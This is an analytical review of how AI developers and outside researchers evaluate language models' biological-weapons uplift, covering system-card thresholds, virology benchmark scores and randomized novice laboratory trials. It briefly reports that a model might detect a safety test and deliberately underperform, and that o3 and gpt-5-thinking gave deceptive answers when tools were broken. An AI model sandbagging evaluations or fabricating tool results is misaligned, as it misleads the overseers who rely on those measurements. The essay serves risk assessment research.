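Anthropic has doubts about the wording of its own thresholds. Anterola and colleagues quote its April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, where Anthropic wrote that it is "hard to be confident" whether a model passes CB-1. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, and help for stronger actors such as expert-backed teams. Anthropic wrote that many models already gave such actors "significant help" if the words were taken literally, but that this reading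 missed the risks its policy was meant to address, and it expected to revise the text. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on an updated threshold for novel weapons, so the CB-2 wording that Anterola and colleagues analysed in July was soon out of date.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 decision

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help those protections are meant to prevent. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers ten kinds of biology test, including trials in which people planned how to acquire a weapon, expert red teaming, long virology tasks, SecureBio's virology questions, knowledge questions and short computational tasks.

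When a developer has to rule out a danger before releasing a model with lighter protections, a poor test counts against the release, and ambiguous results mean the stricter protections apply. As with OpenAI's later decision on ChatGPT agent, the label means that the developer could not rule out the danger. Anterola and colleagues list Opus 4 as having "crossed" CB-1 but note that this was provisional and precautionary, which is an important qualification because failing to rule out a capability is a much weaker result than finding it.

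### GPT-5: High while still "on the cusp"

In August 2025 OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5, as High, but wrote that the model "remains on the cusp" of being able to help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had used the same phrase about its models in February. OpenAI had cited accumulated progress when it treated ChatGPT agent as High, but for gpt-5-thinking it acted "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later updates that might be more capable.

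The test results fit this account, because GPT-5 was hardly better at biology than o3. On the tacit knowledge questions, o3 still scored highest. On TroubleshootingBench, the set of unpublished laboratory procedures, gpt-5-thinking led o3 by one percentage point, or one or two of the 156 questions. ChatGPT agent with browsing still scored highest on ProtocolQA.

OpenAI also published a score that serves as a warning sign, which its earlier explanations of biology ratings had lacked. For TroubleshootingBench, it used 36.4%, the result of the 80th-percentile expert among 12 scientists with doctorates. This gives outsiders one threshold to compare results against, although OpenAI did not explain how much passing this test would count relative to the other results.

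The text of the biology section mentions browsing only for ChatGPT agent's ProtocolQA result. In runs of that test with browsing, OpenAI blocked a list of websites, used a classifier to flag possible cheating, and had people review every flagged run. The card does not report how many runs the classifier flagged or how much the scores changed.

SecureBio tested GPT-5 independently through the API. It ran each test ten times and compared the released models with helpful-only versions. It also included xAI's Grok 4. All figures are percentages.

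| Test | GPT-5, released | GPT-5, helpful-only | o3, released | o3, helpful-only | Grok 4 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4 | 37.7 | 42.0 | – | – | 22.6 |
| The same test, text-only questions | 46.0 | 40.6 | 44.8 | 40.4 | 45.8 | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7 | 42.9 | 58.3 | 46.0 | 51.4 | 30.8 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0 | 48.2 | 49.2 | 41.1 | 51.7 | 32.4 |
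| World-Class Biology | 47.6 | 46.6 | 44.1 | 47.3 | 37.4 | – |

The helpful-only versions scored 11 and 12 points lower on the Human Pathogen test, even though they do not refuse. Run-to-run variation cannot explain the gap, because the scores are averages over ten runs and the standard deviation between runs was about three points or less for each version. A helpful-only score is therefore not necessarily the worst case. The training that removes refusals may also damage other abilities, or the helpful-only versions may come from different stages of development.

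SecureBio also set tasks that required the model to act over many steps. The released GPT-5 refused all of them. The helpful-only version performed about as well as o3 and well above experienced people on the agent tests overall, but it scored lower than both at programming a laboratory robot for a routine procedure (0.15, against 0.22 for both o3 and the human baseline). A model may therefore outperform experts at answering questions about laboratory work and still fail to automate a standard part of that work.

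### Google, xAI and Perplexity

In November 2025 Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro as below CBRN uplift level 1, according to Anterola and colleagues. That month Anthropic kept its new Claude Opus 4.5 at CB-1. These ratings are on different scales, so a reader can infer little from them about which model was more capable in biology. On Edison Scientific's later test of protocol troubleshooting, the basic configuration of Gemini 3 Pro scored the same as that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic treated as CB-1, though one test cannot show that two models are equally dangerous.

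Evidence about a company's models can also come from outside the company. SecureBio's results place Grok 4 close to GPT-5 on practical virology, above it on molecular biology, and about ten points below it on World-Class Biology. SecureBio had drawn its literature-search questions for ChatGPT agent from World-Class Biology. However, the GPT-5 card does not state whether the models could search during these runs, so the gap may reflect differences in stored knowledge, reasoning or retrieval. OpenAI's gpt-oss study included biology tests of Perplexity's Deep Research agent. SecureBio and OpenAI measured capability and did not assess the safeguards or users of the other companies' products, so neither set of results is a risk rating.

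### From known weapons to novel ones

By 2026, the leading developers had largely stopped asking whether their best models fell below the lower risk threshold. In April, OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High, its lower threshold, and used the tests mainly to rule out Critical, according to Anterola and colleagues' description of the model's system card. Anthropic assumed its models had reached CB-1 and examined whether they had also reached the higher threshold, CB-2.

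Whether Anthropic's models reached CB-2 became less certain over the year. In June Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" (in text reposted as *Claude Fable 5*). It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gave that model the same rating, CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic found only modest differences between Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had assessed shortly before. Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1, and these limited its ability to replace scarce human expertise.

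Two models with the same CB-1 rating may have different protections, so the rating no longer indicates which filters a model has. Opus 5 had the same biology rating as the larger Fable and Mythos models but less restrictive filters. Zvi Mowshowitz objected to this in July in *Claude Opus 5*, asking why Fable needed the stricter filters if Opus 5 did not. According to him, Anthropic explained that Opus 5 wasted effort checking its own work and misjudged the scope of tasks. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the stricter biological safeguards it had applied to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

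### What the Mythos 5.1 assessment tested

The system card for Mythos 5.1 describes its test set-up unusually clearly. In the exercises with people, Anthropic generally gave participants an earlier helpful-only version with extended reasoning, web search and research tools. This made the model more like a deep research agent than it would have been answering from memory. Anthropic also used the helpful-only version for several of its automated CB-1 results, but ran the automated CB-2 tests on the final version.

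Experts in biology, chemistry and defence developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means the model provided nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and 1 means it provided a basic synthesis of the published record, about what a junior specialist could produce. At 2 the model saves an expert meaningful time, at 3 it resembles a knowledgeable specialist, and at 4 it offers insights that few people in the world could. Models can score points for combining public material, which is a sensible response to the objection that everything is already online.

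The biologists' median score was 2. Two of the chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. No expert rated it at the level of a world-leading expert. The experts found it very reliable for reviewing literature and strong on high-level planning, and considered the resulting scenarios largely feasible. Nobody ran the exercise without web search, so the results cannot show whether the literature came from search or from the model's training data.

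Anthropic also had its STEM fellows try the task with instructions similar to the experts'. The model contributed much of the design, but the plans were only marginally feasible because of gaps in protocols and operations. The fellows said they had to draw on their own subject knowledge to frame useful questions. One would expect novices to have the same difficulty, probably to a greater degree because they lack the fellows' scientific background.

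Mythos 5.1 also tended to offer optimistic plans and dismiss real obstacles until a user challenged it, which is even more directly relevant to novices. Reviewers found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more and figures that the model had guessed. People who knew how to challenge the model usually caught such mistakes, while others carried them forward. Web search had evidently not solved the problem, though the model could have used it to check some of its figures.

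One exercise used a defensive task to test whether the model could replace expertise. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the teams included a plant-disease specialist. These specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

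This suggests the model closed much of the gap between the generalists and the specialists. But five teams are too few to measure how much, no team worked without the model, and all the biologists already had doctorates. The specialists also noticed a trade-off that the model had missed. The exercise is more informative about CB-2, which concerns replacing rare expertise, than about people with a basic technical background.

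### The argument over CB-2

Outside reviewers questioned how firmly this evidence supports the CB-2 judgement. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that most of the case rests on exercises with people, in which the model failed to show strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical advice. These exercises are expensive to repeat and depend on a small panel, and the chemists' scores show how much can depend on who takes part.

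The case has another weakness, which Anthropic partly acknowledged when it wrote that the poor calibration might be more pronounced in the helpful-only version that the red teamers used. If so, the final model could be better at the skills whose absence kept it below CB-2. This is a realistic concern because in SecureBio's GPT-5 results, both helpful-only models did worse than the released versions on several tests. However, the biologists who had evaluated both Mythos models rated Mythos 5.1 no higher than Mythos 5, so there was no sign of a sudden improvement that the rating missed.

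The automated CB-2 tests are easier to repeat, and their results are less reassuring. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, supplied a set of RNA sequences with numerical scores. The model had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones with high scores, using no more than two hours of computing. Dyno had given the same task to 57 of the leading candidates for American jobs combining biology and machine learning. Mythos 5.1's average result exceeded the group's 75th percentile for design and its 90th for prediction.

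Anthropic treats this ability as necessary for designing novel sequences but far from sufficient for a weapon. The test is harmless, and its data are unpublished, so a search could not retrieve the answers. It therefore measures analysis well but is a poor guide to what a research agent gains from the web.

### Anthropic's uplift trials

The April 2026 card for Mythos Preview lists two uplift trials, one on a virology protocol and the other on catastrophic scenarios. According to the wiki page *Claude Mythos Preview*, people in the protocol trial averaged 11.6 critical failures with only the internet, 6.5 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview.

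Participants using Mythos Preview made 63% fewer critical failures than the internet control group. If failures occur independently and average *m* per protocol, the chance of a protocol with none is *e*⁻ᵐ, or about 1 in 110,000 for the internet group, 1 in 670 with Opus 4.6 and 1 in 74 with Mythos Preview. But in practice failures probably cluster, with a few capable people making far fewer than average, so the chances could be much higher in every group. The calculation mainly shows that a large relative reduction in failures can still leave most protocols flawed.

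The trial cannot isolate browsing, because the model's users benefit from everything it knows, reasons out and retrieves.

Anterola and colleagues report earlier results as ratios of raw protocol scores. The ratio was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, just below the 2.0 that Anthropic had set in advance as a signal. They add that Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, and describe progress in these trials as "non-monotonic". They note that the trials were small and the figures had no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the reversal may be due to chance. A model might also recognise that it is in a safety test and deliberately underperform.

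The later results weaken their description. People had fewer critical failures with Opus 4.6 than with the internet alone, and fewer still with Mythos Preview, a further improvement that results ending at Opus 4.6 would not show. These figures come from a secondary source and use a different measure from the ratios, so the two series are not exactly comparable.

### Virology scores and worn-out tests

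Several tests no longer distinguish between leading models. In February 2025, OpenAI said its long-form questions were approaching saturation. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on Anthropic's two long virology tasks, where the company considered 0.80 notable. Anthropic plans to drop a test of whether models can design DNA that gets past suppliers' screening, because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card's risk chapter, Mythos Preview saturated many of Anthropic's concrete tests, so the conclusion that catastrophic risk remained low involved judgement calls.

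Models still score below the maximum on the Virology Capabilities Test. The table compares the approximate scores that Anterola and colleagues list with figures from system cards or summaries of those cards.

| Model | Anterola and colleagues | System card or summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41% | 41.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | "Not reported" | 57.4% |
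| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 56% on the old set-up, 59% on the new |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 59% on the old set-up, 55% on the new |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | 58% on the new set-up |

Expert virologists average about 22%, so the best models now score more than two and a half times as high. The 17-point rise since GPT-5 is too large to be chance. If the test has 350 questions, as OpenAI reported, a score of 58% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, and the rise is more than four times the standard error of the difference. Virology performance has clearly improved since July 2025, when ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models.

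The scoring exaggerates the change, however, because it gives no partial credit. Under the earlier assumption of five independent statements per question, a model that scores 41% judges about 84% of statements correctly, and one that scores 58% judges about 90% correctly, compared with 74% for the human experts. The models still lead, but scoring two and a half times as high as the experts does not mean knowing two and a half times as much virology.

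Small score differences between recent models are not worth interpreting. When Anthropic updated the test to support newer models' reasoning settings, Opus 5's score fell four points and Mythos 5's rose three, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider these changes meaningful.

### Checking the comparison across generations

Anterola and colleagues' table is a useful summary, but several entries do not match other sources. Its virology score for Opus 4.6 is six points below the score in the summary of the Mythos Preview card, perhaps because SecureBio and Anthropic ran the test differently. The table dates GPT-4o to August 2024 and cites RAND's finding of no significant uplift for it, but RAND published that study seven months earlier and had tested chatbots from the summer of 2023, not GPT-4o. The paper also describes ProtocolQA as approaching saturation, whereas every model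 in the GPT-5 card scored below the median scientist.

A more important problem is that the table's row for Claude Opus 4 probably combines two different uplift trials. It puts the ratio of 1.82, which comes from scores on protocols, next to the failure to rule out CB-1, but Anthropic's card for that model describes a trial about acquiring a weapon. The card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic (2025), lists an "ASL-4 virology uplift trial", named after the protections above ASL-3. If the ratios come from that series, the signal at 2.0 concerned the higher threshold.

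This affects the paper's main proposal for biology. Anterola and colleagues suggest that experts estimate, as a range, how much AI raises the chance of success at each stage of an attack. A computer would then draw values from those ranges many times and calculate the overall uplift each time. The common threshold would take effect if the 90th percentile of the results exceeded a ratio set in advance, such as Anthropic's 2.0, and if the uplift came from the stages that hold attackers back most. The test is meant to be cautious, since a one-in-ten chance of exceeding the ratio would be enough. But the paper proposes this as the lower threshold, equivalent to CB-1 and High, so a ratio taken from a trial about the higher threshold may be the wrong one to use.

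Their model of an attack also qualifies the common argument that physical obstacles will stop an attacker even if AI removes the informational ones. Some stages have several possible routes. If two routes each have an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. An assessment that considers only one route underestimates the attacker's chances at that stage. Physical barriers may still be the main obstacle, but showing that a single route is hard does not establish this.

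The newer cards support the paper's central finding that no biology test is at once unsaturated, independently validated and broad enough to cover an entire attack. The virology test is still informative but covers a narrow set of skills. Anthropic's human exercises cover more, but outsiders cannot repeat them. The paper's complaint that many evaluations focus on novices instead of experts looks less current, since the Mythos 5.1 assessment focused mostly on experts and rare expertise. If that trend continues, developers may assume that novices can get meaningful help and never measure how much.

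### Whether outsiders can still isolate the effect of browsing

Outsiders cannot calculate the effect of browsing from the biology results in the GPT-5 or Mythos 5.1 cards. The biology text of the GPT-5 card does not report any scores both with and without search. Anthropic's exercises with human participants generally included web search and had no matching group without it. Its account of the automated CB-1 tests does not mention web access and refers readers to earlier cards for details of the set-up.

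OpenAI could have published the biology results with browsing both enabled and disabled, which is not technically difficult. It reported factual errors this way in the same GPT-5 card, and found that gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer than o3 in both settings.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) states that, except where noted, its evaluations took place in "an offline setting". This does not settle whether the model could browse the web, because "offline" may not mean that it had no internet access. The GPT-5 card uses the word for tests on a fixed set of messages, as opposed to measurements of live traffic.

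An outsider cannot isolate the effect of browsing by comparing one model's score with search to another's without it in a different document, because other differences between the tests also change scores. Browsing changed OpenAI's biology scores by at most seven points in the comparisons it reported in 2025. Switching from a released model to a helpful-only one changed some scores by 11 or 12 points, and Anthropic's new test set-up changed others by three or four.

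Independent testers could compare scores with and without browsing, since OpenAI's API lets developers use its models without it. Refusals are the main obstacle. In a 2026 evaluation of an unreleased model, SecureBio noted that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two of its tests. To correct for this, it scored only the questions they answered, but those may be easier or less sensitive than the rest. If search made a model more likely to refuse, the set of answered questions would also change, and the difference in scores would no longer reflect only the effect of browsing.

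An outside tester therefore needs a helpful-only version of the model and unpublished questions, both of which SecureBio has had. The tester would also need to tell the model that search is unavailable, because some models invent results when a tool fails. In OpenAI's tests with deliberately broken tools, including web browsing, o3 gave deceptive answers 61% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 11%. Disabling search without telling the model could make the offline model look worse than it is, and so exaggerate what browsing adds.

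## Trials with people who have a model, the web, or both

Developers' own trials, such as OpenAI's quiz for ChatGPT agent and Anthropic's protocol exercises, measured only written work. Between December 2025 and February 2026, researchers outside the AI companies published three studies of novices, two of them in working laboratories. Participants with models did much better on most computer-based tasks, but not clearly better at laboratory work.

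### A pilot at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre. None had worked in a biology laboratory. Five, chosen at random, could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the researchers encouraged them to turn on ChatGPT's deep research mode. The other five could use the internet but no AI tools. All ten attempted a common, harmless procedure in bacterial genetics that takes about three days, and anyone who failed could try once more.

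| Outcome | o1 and the internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Chemical analysis confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The model group did better in every row, but the groups are tiny. Four of the ten people succeeded on their first attempt, and chance alone would put three or more of them in the model group 26% of the time. In each of the other two rows, chance alone would give the model group a lead at least as large half the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues described the results as consistent with uplift and made no stronger claim.

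The completion rates also overstate what either group could have done alone, because a specialist offered help when participants got stuck, for example with wording another prompt. The researchers thought the task was too easy to reveal much uplift, since most people without the model finished it too.

Of the two laboratory studies, only the pilot explicitly offered a deep research mode, but it provides little evidence about what the mode contributed. Romero-Severson and colleagues did not report how often people used it. In early trial runs, they used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, which kept describing a red button that the laboratory's equipment did not have. The problem seemed to disappear with o1 and deep research. Web search, o1's reasoning, or the switch to text may have helped. OpenAI built deep research on a version of o3, so people who used the mode may have been using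 a model other than o1. Some complained that the long answers slowed them down.

OpenAI provided technical advice and access to the models, and Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the work as a partnership with the company. Laboratory staff ran and analysed the experiment, so it was more independent than a developer's internal test, but not fully independent of OpenAI.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that such studies should not aim for statistical significance, because people vary too much and outcomes are too hard to measure. They recommended observing in detail where people go wrong. This is a good way to learn how a model helps or misleads someone, but establishing whether people do better with the model overall requires a control group and many more participants.

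### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it between June and August 2025 with 153 people who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They are therefore more like the novice in OpenAI's framework, who has a basic technical background, than like the general public.

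Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 after its release in August. The models ran without safety classifiers, which removed one source of refusals. In describing the intervention, the researchers do not say whether participants could use built-in web search or deep research modes, so some may have had a browsing agent and others only a model that could not browse.

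The researchers blocked the control group's access to AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. Ordinary internet users in 2025 did not face this restriction, but it brings the control group closer to OpenAI's official baseline, the tools available in 2021. Four of the 76 people admitted using AI occasionally, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

Participants attended 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks: measuring liquids, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. For each task they received a goal but no instructions, and chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant items. They could repeat a task as often as they liked. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

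The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers lowered the threshold for success in virus production after the study ended but before they learned who was in which group, so they could not have chosen it to favour one group.

The work was easier than an unaided attempt because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and never had to join the tasks into one continuous project. But they had only eight weeks and could not study at home, which made it harder. Two philanthropic foundations and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, funded the trial. The forum advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

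### Four people against five

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

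The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. If models truly doubled the completion rate, from 5% to 10%, about eight people with models and four without would finish on average. By chance, however, fewer people would finish with models than without about one time in 12. If models instead halved the rate, from 6.6% to 3.3%, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that four or more people with models would finish. The actual result would be unsurprising in either case, so the trial does not rule out a moderate benefit or a moderate harm.

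The p-value of 0.76 does not narrow this range, because it comes from a one-sided test that can detect whether models help but not whether they hinder.

Hong and colleagues calculated their sample size by assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish, but far fewer did. Given how few people in the internet group finished, they later estimated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

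In a companion study, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) had expected completion rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. The trial cannot rule out the 2.25-fold increase those forecasts imply, but completion in the model group was clearly lower than forecast. Four of the 77 people in that group succeeded, compared with the roughly 21 expected at a rate of 27%. A standard calculation from this result puts the true rate for novices with models between about 2% and 13%. The trial provides much better evidence that few novices finish this work in eight weeks than about whether models change their chances.

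Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported in May 2026 that Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, said people should not dismiss the fact that some novices succeeded, even though the rate was low. Five of the nine who completed the core tasks did so without a language model.

### Partial progress

Because the main outcome was rare, Hong and colleagues also analysed all five tasks together. They assumed that the effects on different tasks are related, so tasks with many successes help to estimate the effect on tasks with few. They estimated that people with models succeed at a typical task 1.42 times as often as people without them, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that models help at all. The upper limit happens to match that of the main result, but this interval is for a single task, not the whole core sequence. They had not planned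 this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than a registered outcome.

They concluded that models probably do not make a novice more than 2.6 times as likely to succeed at such a task. That limit does not apply to a long project. If a project needs three independent tasks and models multiply the chance of success at each by 1.42, they multiply the overall chance by 1.42³, or 2.9. In the trial, the same analysis gave a multiplier of only 1.32 for the three core tasks together (interval 0.69 to 2.35), perhaps because the same capable people tended to succeed at all of them.

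The largest apparent benefit was in growing cells. Of the participants with models, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059), and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% with models and 62.5% without (p = 0.025). The researchers did not adjust for testing several outcomes, so the second p-value somewhat overstates the evidence.

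People with models also tended to get further through each task. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports a lead at 16 of 17. The results at each step are not independent, because a group that leads at the first step of a task will often keep its lead at later ones. An analysis that accounts for the order of the steps put the probability that models helped people advance at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. This is fairly good evidence of a modest benefit in getting started, which might matter to someone with more than eight weeks.

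### Novices on computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. The researchers recruited 57 biology novices for eight sets of tasks. Ten people, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered short questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience, did long coding and design tasks, each under only one of these conditions.

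All participants could search the web. Those with models could also use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and several others, and could consult Gemini Deep Research once an hour. They used Deep Research in 37.5% of these tasks. For some tests, experts answered questions using the web but no models.

| Task set | Novices, web only | Novices, web and models | Experts, web only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
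| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Lower than with models | 25.3% | 32.5% |
| Coding task on DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | Not tested |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | Not tested |

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices' accuracy was about 5% without models and a little over 17% with them, or about three and a half times as high. The researchers wrote that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer rather than the proportion of correct answers. A person who is right 5% of the time has odds of 0.05 / 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying this by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which corresponds to a success rate of 18%.

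The effect is still large, and the interval excludes a small one. But nearly all the answers to the short questions came from the same ten people, so the finding may generalize less well to other novices than to other questions. On the virology test, people with only the web barely beat blind guessing, which would score about 3% on questions with five statements. The comparison with experts also favors the novices, who had up to 90 minutes per question on these tests, while experts had 15 to 30.

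Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of novices with models. One exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model scored 21.1%. Some participants had found questions from that test online, as browsing agents can, so contamination may explain part of the novices' lead.

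In the long virology design task, the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it, and models provided no measurable advantage. This may be because much of a model's value on such tasks lies in finding the right source. The evidence is weak because it comes from one task with about 15 participants, and some models refused to help. Models also helped most on a coding task, where finding papers was probably less important.

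Zhang and colleagues also reported that 89.6% of participants with models did not indicate any difficulty getting past safeguards. This figure is based on what participants wrote about their work, so it does not show that the models answered every request.

### The UK AI Security Institute's findings

According to Hindustan Times, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that leading models could reliably produce scientific protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. This finding does not show what a novice could do with those protocols.

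Hong and colleagues cite the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* among the few earlier sources on hands-on laboratory work, and describe those studies as small, short or both. Neither account states how many novices took part, what the control condition was or whether the models could browse. The institute's work therefore adds to the evidence that models can write good protocols, but cannot resolve the difference between the two larger studies.

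### Why results on paper and at the bench diverge

Both studies used many of the same models from mid-2025, so the age of the models does not explain the difference. Some of the difference comes from how the researchers expressed their results. The improvement in growing cells, from 55.3% to 68.8%, is a risk ratio of 1.25 but an odds ratio of 1.79. Even on the same measure, the effect on computer-based tasks is about twice as large or more.

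Tests give users complete questions, whereas people in the lab have to work out what to ask. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to do this.

People fail to use some of a model's ability even before they reach a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues found that novices often scored below the models they consulted, even though the questions were already clear. In the laboratory trial, people sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, an easy way to show a model what had gone wrong. Yet neither heavier use nor more images predicted success at growing cells. People may have needed more skill with models than four hours of training gave them, or those who were struggling may have asked for more help, which would hide a benefit from heavier use.

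Errors also matter more in a laboratory than on a test, where a wrong answer loses only one mark. A wrong choice of material can waste several days and spoil the later steps. Advice that is mostly good may therefore raise test scores without helping many more people finish the laboratory work.

Finally, some laboratory knowledge is easier to show than to describe. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Online videos may therefore show techniques that textbooks leave out. A text-based research agent can find these videos but cannot easily convey what they show in a written report, which would reduce its advantage over a person who watches them.

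### Wrong advice or missing skill

Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, attributes weak results at the bench to a lack of tacit knowledge, which is the usual explanation. On this view, better models will keep helping with planning but do little for the physical steps.

Researchers from SecureBio and RAND reached a different conclusion after studying the conversations that participants in the Active Site trial had with their models. Their 2026 analysis, *Why Didn't LLMs Uplift Novices in the Lab?*, found that the models often gave incorrect advice. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, this suggests that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Joe Torres, the trial's other senior author, also told Hindustan Times about answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

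The results for individual tasks support the analysis. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells within eight weeks, although people often cite this as a skill that depends on practice because it requires sterile technique and an eye for healthy cells. Models seemed to help most with this task. Assembling DNA depends more on choosing the right sequences and materials, which a person can do at a desk. The researchers had expected models to raise success at this task by 27 percentage points, but found no significant improvement. Models frequently produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models submitted their first order sooner, but they ordered the correct materials at about the same rate as people without them.

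If manual skill were the only obstacle, we would expect the opposite pattern. The comparison is imperfect because participants chose which tasks to work on and the tasks became available at different times. It is still good evidence that mid-2025 models failed partly at work they were supposed to be good at.

Wrong advice from models may explain why the model group saw no benefit, but it cannot explain why the internet-only group, which had no models, also did much worse than expected. Something else made the work hard for everyone, such as limited time, poor manual skill or difficulty understanding the task. The summary in Homeland Security Newswire gives no error rates, so readers cannot tell from it how many of the model group's failures resulted from bad advice. METR (2026) noted that wrong advice is hard to find in hundreds of pages of conversations.

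The two explanations also overlap. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied the history of weapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help cannot tell when its advice is bad. An experienced biologist might have rejected a wrong material immediately. That judgement is a form of tacit knowledge, and when a novice lacks it, the model's error leads to a failed experiment.

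If bad advice was the main reason for the weak result, more accurate models should produce more uplift at the bench, but they should make little difference if the main reason was a lack of manual skill. Torres told Hindustan Times that newer models seemed less likely to invent plausible but incorrect sequences, so repeating the trial with them could help show which reason mattered more.

Web access might not have prevented the errors in DNA assembly. Participants already had the sequences of the fragments and finished products, so the task depended more on analysing them correctly than on finding them. Sequence analysis software would probably have been more useful than a search engine. In other tasks where a model gave wrong instructions for a common technique, a search might have found the right ones.

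### The three-group comparison

None of these studies can separate the benefit of the model from the benefit of its web access. The table shows what each one compared.

| Study | Web access within the model | Control group | Group with the same model offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Deep research mode, encouraged | Web without AI | None |
| Hong and colleagues | Not specified in the description of the models | Web without AI | None |
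| Zhang and colleagues | Deep Research available, used in 37.5% of tasks with models | Web without AI | None |

Participants in the last study chose when to use Deep Research, so comparing tasks done with and without it would not reliably show how much it helped. If they saved it for the hardest questions, it would look less helpful than it was, and if the most capable people used it most, it would look more helpful.

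To isolate the effect of a model's web retrieval, a trial needs at least three randomly assigned groups: people with the web alone, people with a model that can't browse, and people with the same model able to browse. People in all three groups should be free to search the web themselves. Otherwise, the group whose model can't browse would also lose resources such as YouTube, and the trial couldn't separate the effect of the model's searching from that of the person's own.

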